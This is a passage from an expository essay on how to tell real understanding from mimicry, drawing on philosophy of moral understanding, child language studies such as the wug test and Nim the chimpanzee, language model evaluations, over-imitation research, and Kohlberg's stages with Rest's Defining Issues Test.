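A student who has memorised "plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing" can manage the third and fifth by repeating that sentence, and may manage the second with a thesaurus. The altered cases are harder. Suppose a student describes her idea for an essay to a friend, who writes it up in his own words and hands it in as his own idea. A memoriser who has learned to look for copied sentences will find none and let it pass, but a student who understands why plagiarism is wrong will see that the friend has taken something that wasn't his.

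A student who hands in a bought essay hasn't stolen it, since the writer was happy to sell it. Handing it in still seems wrong, presumably because it deceives the examiner. The memoriser will say it is wrong because it is stealing, and a tester who checks only the verdict will mark him correct. The case also casts doubt on the original explanation, because Hills requires *q* to be the real reason for *p*, and stealing may be only part of what is wrong with plagiarism. A student who notices this understands plagiarism better than one who defends the textbook sentence.

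### Can a person learn this by being told?

Hills accepts that people can gain moral knowledge from testimony. A student who trusts her lecturer can learn from a single sentence that plagiarism is wrong, and even why. But being told the reason doesn't enable her to apply it to a case such as using an essay idea she heard at lunch. Hills compares understanding to know-how, like being able to swim, which people get by practising and can hardly get from a description.

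Hills's main example is Eleanor, whose friend Mary has thought hard about vegetarianism and tells her that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. If Mary is right, Eleanor now knows why eating meat is wrong, but she can't say whether the same goes for fish or for animals that farmers treat better. Hills also cites the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but recognises only blatant cases. When women explain why some subtler behaviour is sexist, he can sometimes see it, but he can't apply the lesson to the next case. Peter is right to take the women's word for it, but he would look much more competent than he is on a test made up of cases they have already explained to him.

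Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, replies that understanding is not a state beyond knowledge. For her, the capacity for moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and a person understands why a particular act is wrong when she knows enough about why it is wrong. Mary knows about crowded stalls, unsuitable feed and frightened animals on the way to slaughter, and which of these things happen. Eleanor knows only that something cruel goes on. That would explain why she cannot answer when someone asks about fish, and several weeks of conversation with Mary might teach her enough to answer.

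Sliwa points out that it sounds odd to say someone understands why Stalin was evil but doesn't know why. This is decent evidence that understanding requires knowledge, but it doesn't show that knowledge is enough. Critics argue that it isn't, using the example of a person who accepts every step of a mathematical proof on a teacher's word and still can't see how the conclusion follows. Sliwa answers that this person may have learned only that the teacher's sentences are true, without learning what they say. But if knowing what the sentences say includes seeing how one step leads to the next, her "enough knowledge" is hard to tell apart from Hills's abilities.

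In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd takes a position between the two, arguing that testimony can be a source of understanding when the hearer's own background thinking contributes significantly. A listener who already has views about credit and ownership may grasp the point about plagiarism as soon as she hears it, while another learns only a slogan. A tester need not settle most of this dispute, since all three philosophers would expect the person with only the slogan to fail on altered cases.

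However, Hills and Sliwa disagree about Julie. In Sliwa's example, Julie is honest and kind, and she reliably does the right thing because she notices what matters in a situation. When asked to explain, she shrugs and says it would be unkind not to help. Julie lacks several of the abilities on Hills's list, but Sliwa credits her with deep moral understanding. Sliwa thinks being good at explanations is excellent evidence of understanding, but isn't what understanding consists of. She also cites George Orwell's account of an execution in Burma. Orwell saw the prisoner step aside to avoid a puddle on his way to the gallows, and only then realised what it means to kill a healthy man. He did not reason his way to this, and he did not gain a better command of moral arguments.

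Tests of paraphrase and explanation will therefore underrate people like Julie, much as asking for a definition underrates the six-year-old with the cake. A tester would do better to present Julie with many varied situations and see what she decides. The same tests tend to overrate fluent speakers, who have explanations ready for everything.

### Explaining a wrong without seeing that it matters

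All six abilities on Hills's list concern why a moral claim is true. In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) argues that the list is incomplete. He imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine and raise its price enormously. The manager can explain in detail that this would be wrong because he could not justify it to the people who could no longer afford the medicine. But he doesn't treat its wrongness as a reason against it, concludes that he should do whatever makes the most money, and goes ahead.

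Dishaw argues that the manager's failing is one of thought as well as feeling, though a natural response is that he understands and just doesn't care. Dishaw compares him with a second manager, who concludes that he should not raise the price but then gives in to temptation. The second manager fails only in motivation, whereas the first never reaches the right conclusion. According to Dishaw, the first manager doesn't understand how a consideration bears on what to do.

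Critics might also deny that the first manager can explain why the price rise is wrong if he doesn't fully understand what wrongness is. Dishaw thinks this sets the standard too high. Someone can explain that her friend became an eye doctor for the pay and the chance to help people, without knowing that eye doctors are physicians. The missing fact would matter only if it were part of the explanation. Similarly, the fact that wrongness counts against an action isn't part of what makes the price rise wrong.

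The objection gives the tester another question to ask. After a student has explained why plagiarism is wrong, the tester can ask whether the student should hand in a copied essay when he is sure to get away with it. If the student considers only the mark he would get, he has missed something, even though he passed Hills's tests. His answer may not be sincere, though, since a student who wants to please will know what to say.

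Dishaw's argument also implies that someone can see everything that matters and still reach the wrong verdict. In his example, Anna, a journalist about to travel to a war zone, has to choose between lying to her parents and leaving them sick with worry. She weighs both considerations carefully and decides to lie, which Dishaw stipulates is the wrong decision. A test that scored only the verdict would give Anna no credit for seeing everything that matters, although her one mistake was in weighing it.

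### The usual order in people

Children generally understand words before they say them. Helen Benedict's *Early lexical development* (1979) followed eight children from the age of about nine months. On average, they understood 50 words at around 13 months but did not say 50 until around 19 months, and they learned to understand new words about twice as fast as they learned to say them. Counts of what babies understand are probably a little too high, since a one-year-old who fetches her shoes when her father stands at the door in his coat may not have needed the word "shoes". But the six-month gap is large, and it makes sense because speakers have to find and pronounce a word that listeners only have to recognise.

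Many two- and three-year-olds can recite the numbers up to ten but will grab a handful if an adult asks for three toys. They have learned the number words like a rhyme. Adults don't usually mistake this for arithmetic, because the request shows at once that the child doesn't know what "three" means.

Comprehension usually comes before production, so people have good reason to treat longer and more demanding speech or writing as evidence of understanding. Someone who can write a thoughtful essay on fair wages can almost certainly answer simple questions about it, so teachers seldom ask such questions unless they suspect that somebody else wrote the essay.

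### The order in language models

West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that this inference fails for language models. Their hypothesis compares a person and a model that are equally good at producing answers to some task *t*. If *g* measures how well each produces and *u* how well each understands, then

*g*(human, *t*) = *g*(model, *t*) implies *u*(human, *t*) − *u*(model, *t*) > ε,

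where ε is some reasonably large margin. In other words, the person should understand the task considerably better than the model.

To measure understanding, the researchers had models choose the right answer from several options and answer questions about text they had just written. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models at the time, on 13 sets of language tasks. On 10 of these, at least one model did better than people at producing answers and worse at choosing them, and on 7 both models did. When GPT-4 had to pick the correct summary of an article, it was right every time if the other summaries were plainly off the subject, but only 19% of the time if they were wrong in subtle ways. People were accurate in both cases. GPT-4 also wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house and, when asked about it, answered that they had sketched only one.

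The comparison with people has weak points. West and colleagues assumed that people could answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The scores for human production came from ratings of answers already in the datasets. The hypothesis is about how models compare with people, so it doesn't require every model to be worse at understanding than at producing. The models they tested are now several generations old.

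*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports a similar check on ten newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model produced something meant to have a certain property and then judged whether it had that property. Across 491 concepts, the results varied widely between models and between tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging their own examples of a concept and 0.67 when judging their own examples of what the concept excludes. Some models rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then failed to choose it.

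These scores measure whether a model agrees with itself, not whether it is right. The boy who thinks "fair" means "equal" would offer equal slices as an example, approve them when asked, and get a perfect score. A model that tends to say yes would also do well at approving its own examples, and the researchers note that they have not fully separated this habit from consistency. In a medical comparison, the more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had identified in earlier AI answers, but within a single model, greater consistency about a concept did not predict more mistakes about it.

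For plain facts, models seem to follow the human order. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. The models consistently learned to recognise a correct answer before they could supply it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to supply the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. GPT 5.4 and models from the Gemini 3 family showed a similar pattern with real stock prices and basketball scores.

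So language models do not always learn to produce something before they can understand it. Recognising the name of a cure requires only a yes-or-no judgement about one short phrase, whereas the tasks GPT-4 failed required comparing long texts that differed in small ways. Understanding an argument about fair wages is more like the second kind of task, so a model's skill at writing one is weaker evidence of understanding than the same skill in a person.

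Even at recognition, the models did less well than they first seemed to. Davidson and colleagues also changed some of the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. When asked for the cure, the models gave the new one, but they often said yes when asked whether the old cure was correct, and they said yes to the new one as well. Similarly, a child who agrees that four stickers each is fair may also agree that seven and one is fair, and a teacher can find this out only by asking about both.

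## How can one tell a learned rule from copying?

A girl who says that equal slices would be "fairer" may have worked out the rule for English comparatives, or she may have heard the word from her father. Nobody has a record of everything she has heard, so even a sentence that surprises her parents could be a copy. A researcher can avoid this problem by inventing a word that she can't have heard.

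### The wug test

In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Jean Berko showed children a picture of a bird-like animal and told them it was a wug. She then showed them a picture of two of the animals and had them finish the sentence "There are two ...". A child who says "witches" may have memorised the word, but a child who forms "gutches" from the invented word "gutch" must have some rule for making plurals. Between 80 and 90 children aged four to seven answered most of the questions, and Berko used the answers of 12 adults to decide which answers were correct.

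The English plural ending has three pronunciations, as in "cats", "dogs" and "glasses". Berko found that 91% of the children could give the plural of the invented word "wug". Only 36% could do so for "tass", another invented word, although 91% gave the plural of "glass" correctly. Most of the others said "one tass, two tass" with complete confidence, and the older children did not do significantly better on such words than the younger ones. On a test that used only real words, these children would have seemed to know a rule that most of them didn't.

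The children probably had a narrower rule, which was to add an "s" or "z" sound unless the word already ended in something similar. They did worst on "niz", which already sounds like a plural. "Wug" is easy partly because English allows only the "z" sound after a hard "g", so a child who knows roughly what to add will get it right. After "kra" both sounds are possible and the child has to choose. For that word, 79% answered correctly, and the rest left it unchanged rather than adding the wrong sound.

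The adults did not always follow the regular rule. Asked for the past tense of "bing", half of them said "bang" or "bung", presumably thinking of words like "sing" and "cling". Only one child in 86 said "bang". Educated adults thus produce new forms both by applying a general rule and by comparing the new word with familiar ones.

The wug test measures command of form but reveals little about meaning. When Berko asked children about the names of familiar things, one said that Friday is the day for fried fish, and another that an airplane is a plain thing that goes in the air. Both children could presumably use these words without anyone noticing their mistaken ideas about them.

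A tester could test "fair" in the same way by inventing a practice. Suppose people at Ana's house "blick" the cake, meaning that whoever arrives last chooses the first slice. Nobody has told the girl whether blicking is fair, so she has no answer to repeat and has to think about what the practice involves. Elicited imitation, by contrast, gives the learner a sentence to rebuild.

### Nim the chimpanzee

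Researchers who taught sign language to apes relied mostly on what the animals produced spontaneously. In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979) studied Nim, a chimpanzee who had lived from two weeks old with people who used American Sign Language. He learned 125 signs. Between his 18th and 35th months, his teachers recorded 19,203 sign combinations of 5,235 kinds.

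Nim combined signs in too many different ways for a chimpanzee to have memorised each combination, and the combinations had some order. He put "more" before another sign 974 times and after it only 124 times. Terrace and colleagues tested whether he just had a habit of putting certain signs first and others last, and found that such habits did not predict how often he made particular pairs. So far, the evidence seemed to favour a rule.

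The researchers then analysed three and a half hours of video. Nim produced 87% of his utterances straight after a teacher's, and 39.1% of these contained only signs the teacher had just used. Such imitations therefore made up about 34% of all his utterances, nearly twice the 18% found in children at a comparable stage. The children's figure fell to 2% as their language developed. Children also expanded on what an adult had said in 21.2% of their utterances, compared with 7.3% for Nim, who mostly added signs such as "me", "Nim", "hug" and "eat". In 71% of the utterances examined, Nim signed at the same time as his teacher, whereas researchers who had filmed children found almost no interruptions.

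In one series of photographs, Nim's teacher signs "you" while Nim signs "me", and "who?" while he signs "cat". Nobody noticed this at the time, including the teachers and visiting experts in sign language, and Nim's "me hug cat" appeared to be a small sentence of his own.

The chimpanzee Nim was doing something like the party guest who builds complaints about fairness out of "bigger" and "only got". A combination of his could be new even if it consisted only of signs his teacher had just made and a few that fit almost any request. The average length of his combinations did not grow over 19 months. When he signed at greater length, he mostly repeated himself, and his most common four-sign combination was "eat drink eat drink".

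Terrace and colleagues saw similar prompting in films of other signing apes, though the films were short and selected. They also questioned a famous story about the chimpanzee Washoe, who signed "water bird" when her trainer pointed out a swan, because she may have been naming the water and then the bird. *Overlooked evidence for semantic compositionality and signal reduction in wild chimpanzees*, however, argues that experiments with captive apes have clearly shown some ability to combine meanings, and cites the chimpanzee Lana, who used an artificial language of symbols. Terrace and colleagues thought Lana had learned sequences like "please machine give apple" by rote and could do little more than change the last item.

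### How a rule would look in a recording

Children learning English say "a dog" and "the cookie" early on, and almost never "the a dog". They may have a rule that lets either article go with any suitable noun, or they may have stored the phrases one at a time. A speaker who has the rule may still use most nouns with only one of the articles. In recordings of young children, only 20–40% of nouns appear with both, and some researchers took this as a sign of memorisation. But the figure is just 25% in the Brown Corpus, a large collection of published English whose writers certainly knew how to use articles.

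Yang (2013), in *Ontogeny and phylogeny of language*, calculated how much overlap a rule should produce. Suppose a girl combines articles and nouns freely, but her rule picks "the" for "slice" two times in three and "a" the rest of the time. If she says "slice" *n* times, it will appear with both articles unless all *n* uses happen to have the same one:

P(both) = 1 − (2/3)^n − (1/3)^n

This gives 44% for two uses and 86% for five. For a single use it gives zero, however well she knows the rule.

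Most nouns in a recording occur only a few times. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the tenth most common noun occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. If there are *N* different nouns, the probability *p* that a given phrase contains the noun of rank *r* is

p = 1 / (r × H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N

Let *S* be the number of phrases in the sample, and *a* and *b* the probabilities of the two articles. Then the probability that this noun appears with both is

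E = 1 − (1 − ap)^S − (1 − bp)^S + (1 − p)^S

One subtracted term is the chance that the noun never appears with the first article, and the other is the chance that it never appears with the second. Both include the chance that the noun doesn't appear at all, so the last term adds that chance back once. Averaging *E* over all the nouns gives the overlap expected from someone who follows the rule.

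With 100 phrases, 50 nouns and the same two-to-one preference, the most common noun is almost certain to appear with both articles. The tenth most common has a 41% chance, and the fiftieth less than 4%. The average across the nouns is about 23%, so a speaker who follows a rule would be expected to show low overlap in a recording of this size.

Yang compared such predictions with the actual figures for nine samples of children's speech and for the Brown Corpus. Their agreement was 0.977 on a measure where 1 means identical. He also simulated a learner that could only repeat pairs of articles and nouns from 1.1 million utterances spoken by adults to children. This learner produced less overlap than the children did in all nine samples of the children's speech.

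Yang looked at eight types of combination in Nim's signing, including "more" or "give" with another sign. Nim used a small number of signs very often, so combining them freely would have produced very high overlap. His actual overlap was well below that, which supports the conclusion from the videos without relying on anyone's interpretation of them.

The calculation tests only whether articles and nouns combine freely. Someone who chose between "a" and "the" by tossing a suitably weighted coin would pass, even though she would sometimes say "I saw the dog" to people who didn't know which dog she meant.

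Researchers also dispute whether Yang's result overstates what two-year-olds know. Pine, Freudenthal and colleagues (2013), in *Do young children have adult-like syntactic categories?*, point out that a child could learn one pattern for naming things, "that's a ...", and another for saying where they are, "on the ...". She would use many nouns in both patterns without realising that "a" and "the" are words of the same kind. Ruling out a learner who only stores whole phrases does not rule out this child.

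Pine and colleagues compared children with their own caregivers, using samples of equal size and the same nouns. Matching the nouns matters because adults know more rare ones, which lower their overlap and can make them look no more flexible than their children. With these controls, the children had significantly less overlap than their caregivers, and the children's overlap increased with age.

Meylan and Frank (2017), in *The Emergence of an Abstract Grammatical Category in Children's Early Speech*, estimated how much a child's use of articles draws on general knowledge about nouns and how much on experience with each noun. Many of the recordings used in the earlier debate were too small to settle it. The densest set covered one child up to 25 months and contained about 4,300 of the child's own phrases with an article and 196,300 from adults. The child seemed to start with very little of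 this general knowledge and to gain it rapidly from around 24 months. Several other sets of recordings showed a similar rise.

Yang was right that low overlap is poor evidence of memorisation. But the controlled comparisons make it more likely that children acquire the rule over months than that they have it from the first time they say "a dog". During those months a child has partly mastered the articles, and there may be no simple answer to whether she is copying or following a rule.

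### New words and phrases from language models

A researcher who trains a language model can keep all of its training text, while anyone studying a child has to guess what she has heard. Alhama, Foushee and colleagues (2024) took advantage of this in *Using computational modeling to validate the onset of productive determiner–noun combinations*. They filmed 64 children at home for 90 minutes every four months, and counted a child as productive once she had used two different nouns with both articles. On average, the children did this at about 30 months, nine months after they first used an article.

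The researchers also trained a small model to fill in words hidden from the parents' side of these conversations. They then gave it the children's sentences with the articles hidden. The model became productive at roughly the same stage as the children. Some of its article-noun combinations appeared nowhere in its training text, so it can't have copied them as whole phrases, and it had no built-in grammatical categories. A simpler model that relied on short strings of words produced too few such combinations.

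However, the model could see the whole sentence around the gap. Alhama and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned that "the" tends to follow "give me", which would be closer to the limited patterns that Pine and colleagues describe. They also mention deaf children whose hearing parents have not exposed them to a sign language. These children invent gestures that combine a determiner (a word or sign like "the" or "that") with a noun. Their parents' gestures contain no such combinations, so the children have nobody to copy them from.

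Weissweiler and colleagues (2023) gave a wug test to a larger model in *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*, asking the ChatGPT of the time to inflect invented words in English, German, Tamil and Turkish. It did far worse than programs designed for the task, especially in English. The researchers used newly invented words because "wug" itself is common online and appears in models' training data.

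McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, checked how much of the text that models wrote freely was new. The overall structure of the models' sentences was at least as novel as in human writing, but their short word combinations were less novel than those in human writing. GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words from its training data. A model can evidently compose one paragraph and copy the next, so a tester who finds one new sentence shouldn't assume that the rest are new.

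A model that produces a new form may be comparing it with similar words rather than applying a rule. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) had GPT-J, an older model whose training text is public, turn invented adjectives into nouns with "-ness" or "-ity". Adjectives in "-ish" nearly always take "-ness", so a rule and a comparison with similar words predict the same answer. Adjectives in "-ive" vary, as in "effectiveness" and "productivity", and for endings like this, comparison with similar words predicted GPT-J's choices much better than rules did.

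Berko's adults also reasoned by analogy when they said "bang", so doing so doesn't make someone a mimic. But the choice of analogy matters. A speaker who has learned that it is unfair to Ana if Tom gets more juice may wrongly conclude that it is also unfair to her if he gets more chores. The two sentences are similar, but extra chores put Tom at a disadvantage.

### Copying the useless parts

Copying irrelevant details can also show that a learner hasn't grasped the rule. Suppose a grandmother always cuts the cake into equal slices and hums while she does it. A girl who understands what makes the division fair will copy the cutting but may leave out the humming.

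Children often copy actions that serve no purpose. Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil studied this in children aged three to five in *The hidden structure of overimitation* (2007). Each child first watched an adult take a toy out of a familiar container, such as a plastic jar, and was praised for pointing out anything silly or unnecessary, such as tapping the jar with a feather. The adult then opened unfamiliar puzzle boxes with a similar mix of useful and useless actions. On their turn, the children tended to repeat the useless actions, even after the adult had told them to do only what was necessary.

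Psychologists call children's copying of useless actions over-imitation. Lyons and colleagues concluded that when children see an adult do something deliberately to an unfamiliar object, they automatically treat the action as part of how the object works. Consistent with this, the children copied less when the useless action involved something not physically connected to the box they were opening. Other psychologists think children see such actions as their group's proper way of doing things, even when they can see that the box would open without them.

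Copying everything can be sensible for a beginner. A guest at a formal dinner in an unfamiliar country may fold her napkin twice because her host did, without knowing whether it is a rule or a private habit. The test is whether she stops once it becomes inconvenient and she has reason to think that nobody requires it. *Rational over-imitation* (Keupp et al., 2016) found that preschool children copied fewer useless actions when copying had a material cost.

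### A newcomer who gets no reply

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn a group's norms from the way its members behave. Three models discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. Two are established members who know and follow a hidden norm, and the third is a newcomer. When the newcomer's message breaks the norm, the others reply only "No response." When it complies, they share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer find the right answer. The group discusses 50 questions in three rounds each. The newcomer mainly watches at first and gradually takes part more.

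The 48 norms are deliberately arbitrary, as many rules in human groups are, such as dress codes. Some require a smiley face, fewer than 30 words, or the word "true" exactly twice. Others use invented words, requiring members to begin with "gramblix" or write "drendal" instead of "and". A model could follow a norm of politeness because it had read about politeness in training, but it can only have learned about "drendal" from the group. Berko used invented words to test plurals for the same reason.

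In the first version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten discussions. It rarely followed the norm, even when Wynn and colleagues used a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%, much lower than when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally.

The researchers then added a component that rewrote the newcomer's messages before the others saw them. They tried four designs:

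- Direct Edit received transcripts of earlier discussions and edited the message to match them.
- Infer + Edit first wrote a description of the norm and then edited the message to comply with it.
- Contrastive compared messages that the group had accepted with messages that it had rejected.
- Theory of Mind kept a record of what each member seemed to believe the norm was.

All four methods could help considerably. The simplest, Direct Edit, did best, following the norm 61% of the time on average. Infer + Edit depended heavily on the model that ran it. It followed the norm 63% of the time with Google's Gemma 4 31B, but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B, two weaker models.

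Some norms were much easier than others. The newcomer followed the norm 61% of the time when it only had to insert a symbol or phrase, but 17% of the time when it had to use a word an exact number of times. Success also varied between two norms that differed only in the invented word that had to begin each message. With Direct Edit running on Qwen3 8B, the newcomer followed the norm 62% of the time when the word was "gramblix" and less than 2% of the time when it was "zorbax". The children Berko tested also found "wugs" easier than "tasses", but "tasses" needs a different ending from "wugs".

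In the next experiment, individual members also had habits that nobody enforced. In one group, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, and the habits were a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish". The newcomer copied these habits, in many cases more often than it followed the norm, and the set-ups that followed the norm best generally copied habits the most. For the lightning-bolt group, the Theory of Mind component produced a description that required all four elements. Designs that took account of rejected messages copied somewhat less, but in a group whose norm was a star, Contrastive missed the star and gave the rule as saying "velmish".

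This is weaker evidence against Direct Edit than against the others, because Direct Edit was told to make each message consistent with the patterns in the transcripts, and copying a star follows that instruction. The Contrastive component was told to find the smallest rule that explained the difference between accepted and rejected messages, so its mistakes are better evidence that it failed to identify the norm.

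The newcomer also lost nothing by adopting the habits, and copying everything would get it into the discussion. It could have found out which features mattered by leaving out one at a time. If the others still replied to a message without a star, the star was not required. None of the four designs included such trials.

Wynn and colleagues made the habits burdensome by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving the other members habits such as opening with a sonnet or setting out their reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. Both the newcomer and its component had information about the limit. A selective imitator would have dropped long habits like the sonnet and kept short ones like the lightning bolt, but accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply in nearly every set-up. With Gemma 4 31B, both fell by more than half.

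The researchers conclude that the models went on copying and ran out of room. This is plausible, but the drop in norm-following is indirect evidence. Filling the transcripts with sonnets may also have made the lightning bolt harder to spot, which would have reduced norm-following even if the newcomer had copied nothing.

The choice of models also limits the result. The newcomer was a small 4-billion-parameter model, and the components with reported averages ran on models much weaker than the best available in October 2026. Gemma 4 31B followed the norms 69% of the time on average, about twice as often as GPT-5 Nano or Qwen3 8B, so stronger models might follow them more often. They might not copy any less, though, since copying tended to increase with norm-following.

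No people took the test. Wynn and colleagues contrast their models with children, who copy selectively, but the evidence about children comes from tasks with physical objects, where a child can often see what an action does. The children Lyons and colleagues studied kept copying after clear instructions to stop, which makes them look rather like the models. Adults who got "No response." from two colleagues would probably start experimenting, but nobody knows how many would discover "drendal", or what else they would learn in the process. A fair comparison would give people the same transcripts, number of attempts and word limit as the models.

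Someone learning the word "fair" can usually use the purpose of the norm to work out which details matter. A girl who watches her grandmother hum while sharing out a cake can ask herself what the humming has to do with how much each person gets. Pointless norms also remove this clue. Nothing about a lightning bolt explains why a group would insist on it, so a newcomer has only the others' reactions to go on.

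## How did tests of moral judgment catch people who only liked the sound of the words?

A girl who notices that adults nod when she says "rights" and "dignity" may keep using the words before she knows what they mean. Psychologists who measure moral judgment have had to allow for this since the 1960s, because the arguments that score highest on their tests also tend to sound the most impressive.

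### Kohlberg's stages

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began by interviewing 72 Chicago boys aged 10, 13 and 16 about moral dilemmas. In the best known, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist wants $2,000 for a drug that might save her, ten times what it costs him. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half the money, and the druggist won't lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz steals the drug. Kohlberg asked whether he should have done so, and why. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) describes the six kinds of reasoning that Kohlberg distinguished. Kohlberg thought people went through them in order, though many stopped before the end.

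1. Obedience: stealing is wrong because it's against the law and Heinz will go to prison.
2. Self-interest and exchange: Heinz may steal the drug if he wants his wife to live, and she might return the favour one day.
3. Good relationships: Heinz is a loving husband, and the druggist is greedy.
4. Social order: if everyone broke the law whenever they felt they had a good reason, there would be chaos.
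5. Social contract and rights: people should generally keep to the laws they have agreed on, but the wife's right to live matters more than property.
6. Universal principles: a just solution is one that all three people could accept without knowing which of them they would be.

Kohlberg called the first two stages preconventional, the next two conventional and the last two postconventional.

An interviewer can't tell someone's stage from their verdict on Heinz. A child at stage 1 and an adult at stage 4 may both object that stealing is against the law, so the interviewer keeps asking questions, such as what sentence a judge should give Heinz. The adult can explain what laws do for a society, while the child can add only that thieves get punished. Kohlberg also warned against scoring people by their vocabulary. Someone at stage 4 may talk about a "right to life" but accept it only because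 the Bible says so, and would presumably put property first if the Bible did.

Few people reached Kohlberg's highest stages of moral reasoning. Stage 5 didn't appear until people's mid-20s and never became common. Kohlberg stopped scoring stage 6, partly because he and other researchers weren't finding people who consistently reasoned that way.

### Liking an argument without understanding it

In 1969 Lawrence Kohlberg, James Rest and Elliot Turiel published a study in which young people heard arguments from different stages. Rest published another in 1973. According to Crain, the participants understood arguments from stages below their own but disliked them, and preferred the highest stage they heard, whether or not they fully understood it.

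Researchers asked people to put the arguments in their own words to find out what they understood. *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, 2001) summarises several such experiments, in which people could accurately paraphrase arguments at most one moral stage above their own. Suppose a boy at stage 3 hears that people should be free to change laws that fail to protect basic rights. He might say it means "you should let people off if they meant well", which turns the argument into one from his own stage. He might still prefer the original to anything he could have said himself.

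Researchers assign people a stage by what they say in an interview, and people usually understand more than they say. This may explain why people could paraphrase reasoning even one stage above their own, which Boom and colleagues find puzzling.

People may prefer higher-stage arguments because they sense that an argument is better before they can say why, as Crain suggests, or because difficult language impresses them. Lawrence Walker and colleagues tested the second explanation in 1984 and found the same pattern after allowing for how difficult the language was. When Boom and colleagues had 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian school pupils sort statements from simplistic to wise, the statements in each set were roughly equal in length, and those from higher stages did not have significantly more complex sentences.

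On average, participants put the statements in Kohlberg's order. They agreed most about the lowest stages and least about the highest, and groups with more advanced moral judgment could put more of the stages in order. People seem to recognise the faults in reasoning they have outgrown reliably but seem less sure about anything more advanced, so rejecting a poor argument is better evidence of understanding than admiring a grand-sounding one.

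### Five items that mean nothing

Rest's Defining Issues Test, first published in 1974, asks people to choose rather than explain, although the early studies had shown that people choose arguments they don't understand. Each dilemma comes with 12 items, which are questions someone might consider in deciding what to do. The participant rates the importance of every item and then ranks the four most important. The first edition has six dilemmas, including Heinz's. *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) introduced a second edition with five new dilemmas.

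In one dilemma, Mustaq Singh's family is starving during a famine, and he thinks about stealing food from a rich man who is hoarding it to sell at a large profit. The items to rate include whether the community should uphold its laws and what values will be the basis for social cooperation. They are deliberately cryptic, so participants must supply the rest of the argument. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) explains that someone who already thinks in a certain way should recognise a fragment of that thinking and rate it highly. To anyone else it should seem pointless or unconvincing.

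Someone could still choose an item because it sounds important. Rest and colleagues therefore included five items that have complicated syntax or lofty words but no meaning. The famine story includes the question "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?", which is presumably one of them. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT* explains that a respondent who doesn't understand a fragment of a real argument can't distinguish it from impressive nonsense.

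The four items a participant ranks highest in each dilemma get 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The P score, the original measure of moral judgment, is the percentage of all these points that go to postconventional items. Points for meaningless items are also totaled separately. Someone who ranks a meaningless item first in two dilemmas has a total of 8. The first edition's checks would reject this person's answers because they reject totals of 8 or more, but the second edition's would accept them because they reject only totals above 10. If the person also ranked a meaningless item second in another dilemma, the total would be 11 and the answers would fail both checks.

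Suppose a man ranks the items purely by sound. In each of five dilemmas, he finds four items equally grand, three of them postconventional and one meaningless, and ranks these four highest, in random order. His meaningless items will get 12.5 points on average, but there is a 22% chance that they get 10 or fewer and he passes the newer check. He would meet the older limit only about 2% of the time. If he passes the newer check, his P score will be at least 80%, compared with an average of 54% for the graduate and professional students who took the first edition in the 1999 study.

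Rest and colleagues chose the newer limits by trial and error, using fake answer sheets, including some filled in to form a Christmas tree. They had worried that the old checks excluded too many people. The old checks rejected 23% of 200 participants, including 58% of the ninth-graders, who were about 14, while the new ones rejected 4%. Most rejections under the old checks came from a different rule, which looks for rankings that contradict the ratings, so we can learn little from these figures about how many people choose by sound.

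A meaningless item also catches only people who can't tell sense from nonsense. The party guest who builds complaints about fairness out of familiar phrases might do well on this test, because he only needs to have noticed that "values" and "cooperation" often appear together and that "epitome" and "eating" don't.

### The case for recognition

Rest and colleagues defend multiple choice by arguing that people know more than they can explain, as with the rules of grammar. Similarly, an adult who can't recall a telephone number from ten years ago may still recognize it in a list. Interviews miss this tacit knowledge, which could be why interviewers so rarely found postconventional reasoning.

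They also suspected that people in interviews repeat the theories of the day. Kohlberg's interviewees talked like John Rawls, and those of his critic Carol Gilligan talked like feminists. In a third project, interviewees said they didn't reason about their moral actions. If this suspicion is right, people can do well in interviews through mimicry too, despite the follow-up questions. But a recognition test demands less than an interview, and leaves out most of the abilities Hills includes in moral understanding, such as explaining a reason in one's own words.

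A separate test of moral comprehension provides the most direct evidence that scores reflect understanding. Participants read 11 paragraphs, each containing a moral argument, and choose which of four sentences best expresses its gist. *Alchemy and Beyond* (Rest, Thoma and colleagues, 1997) reports a correlation of 0.67 between comprehension and P scores among 140 people, from junior high school pupils to graduate students, but only 0.34 among 96 adults aged 25 to 28. The researchers point out that the second group was fairly homogeneous, which tends to lower a correlation. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that a high P score is weak evidence of comprehension among adults of about the same age.

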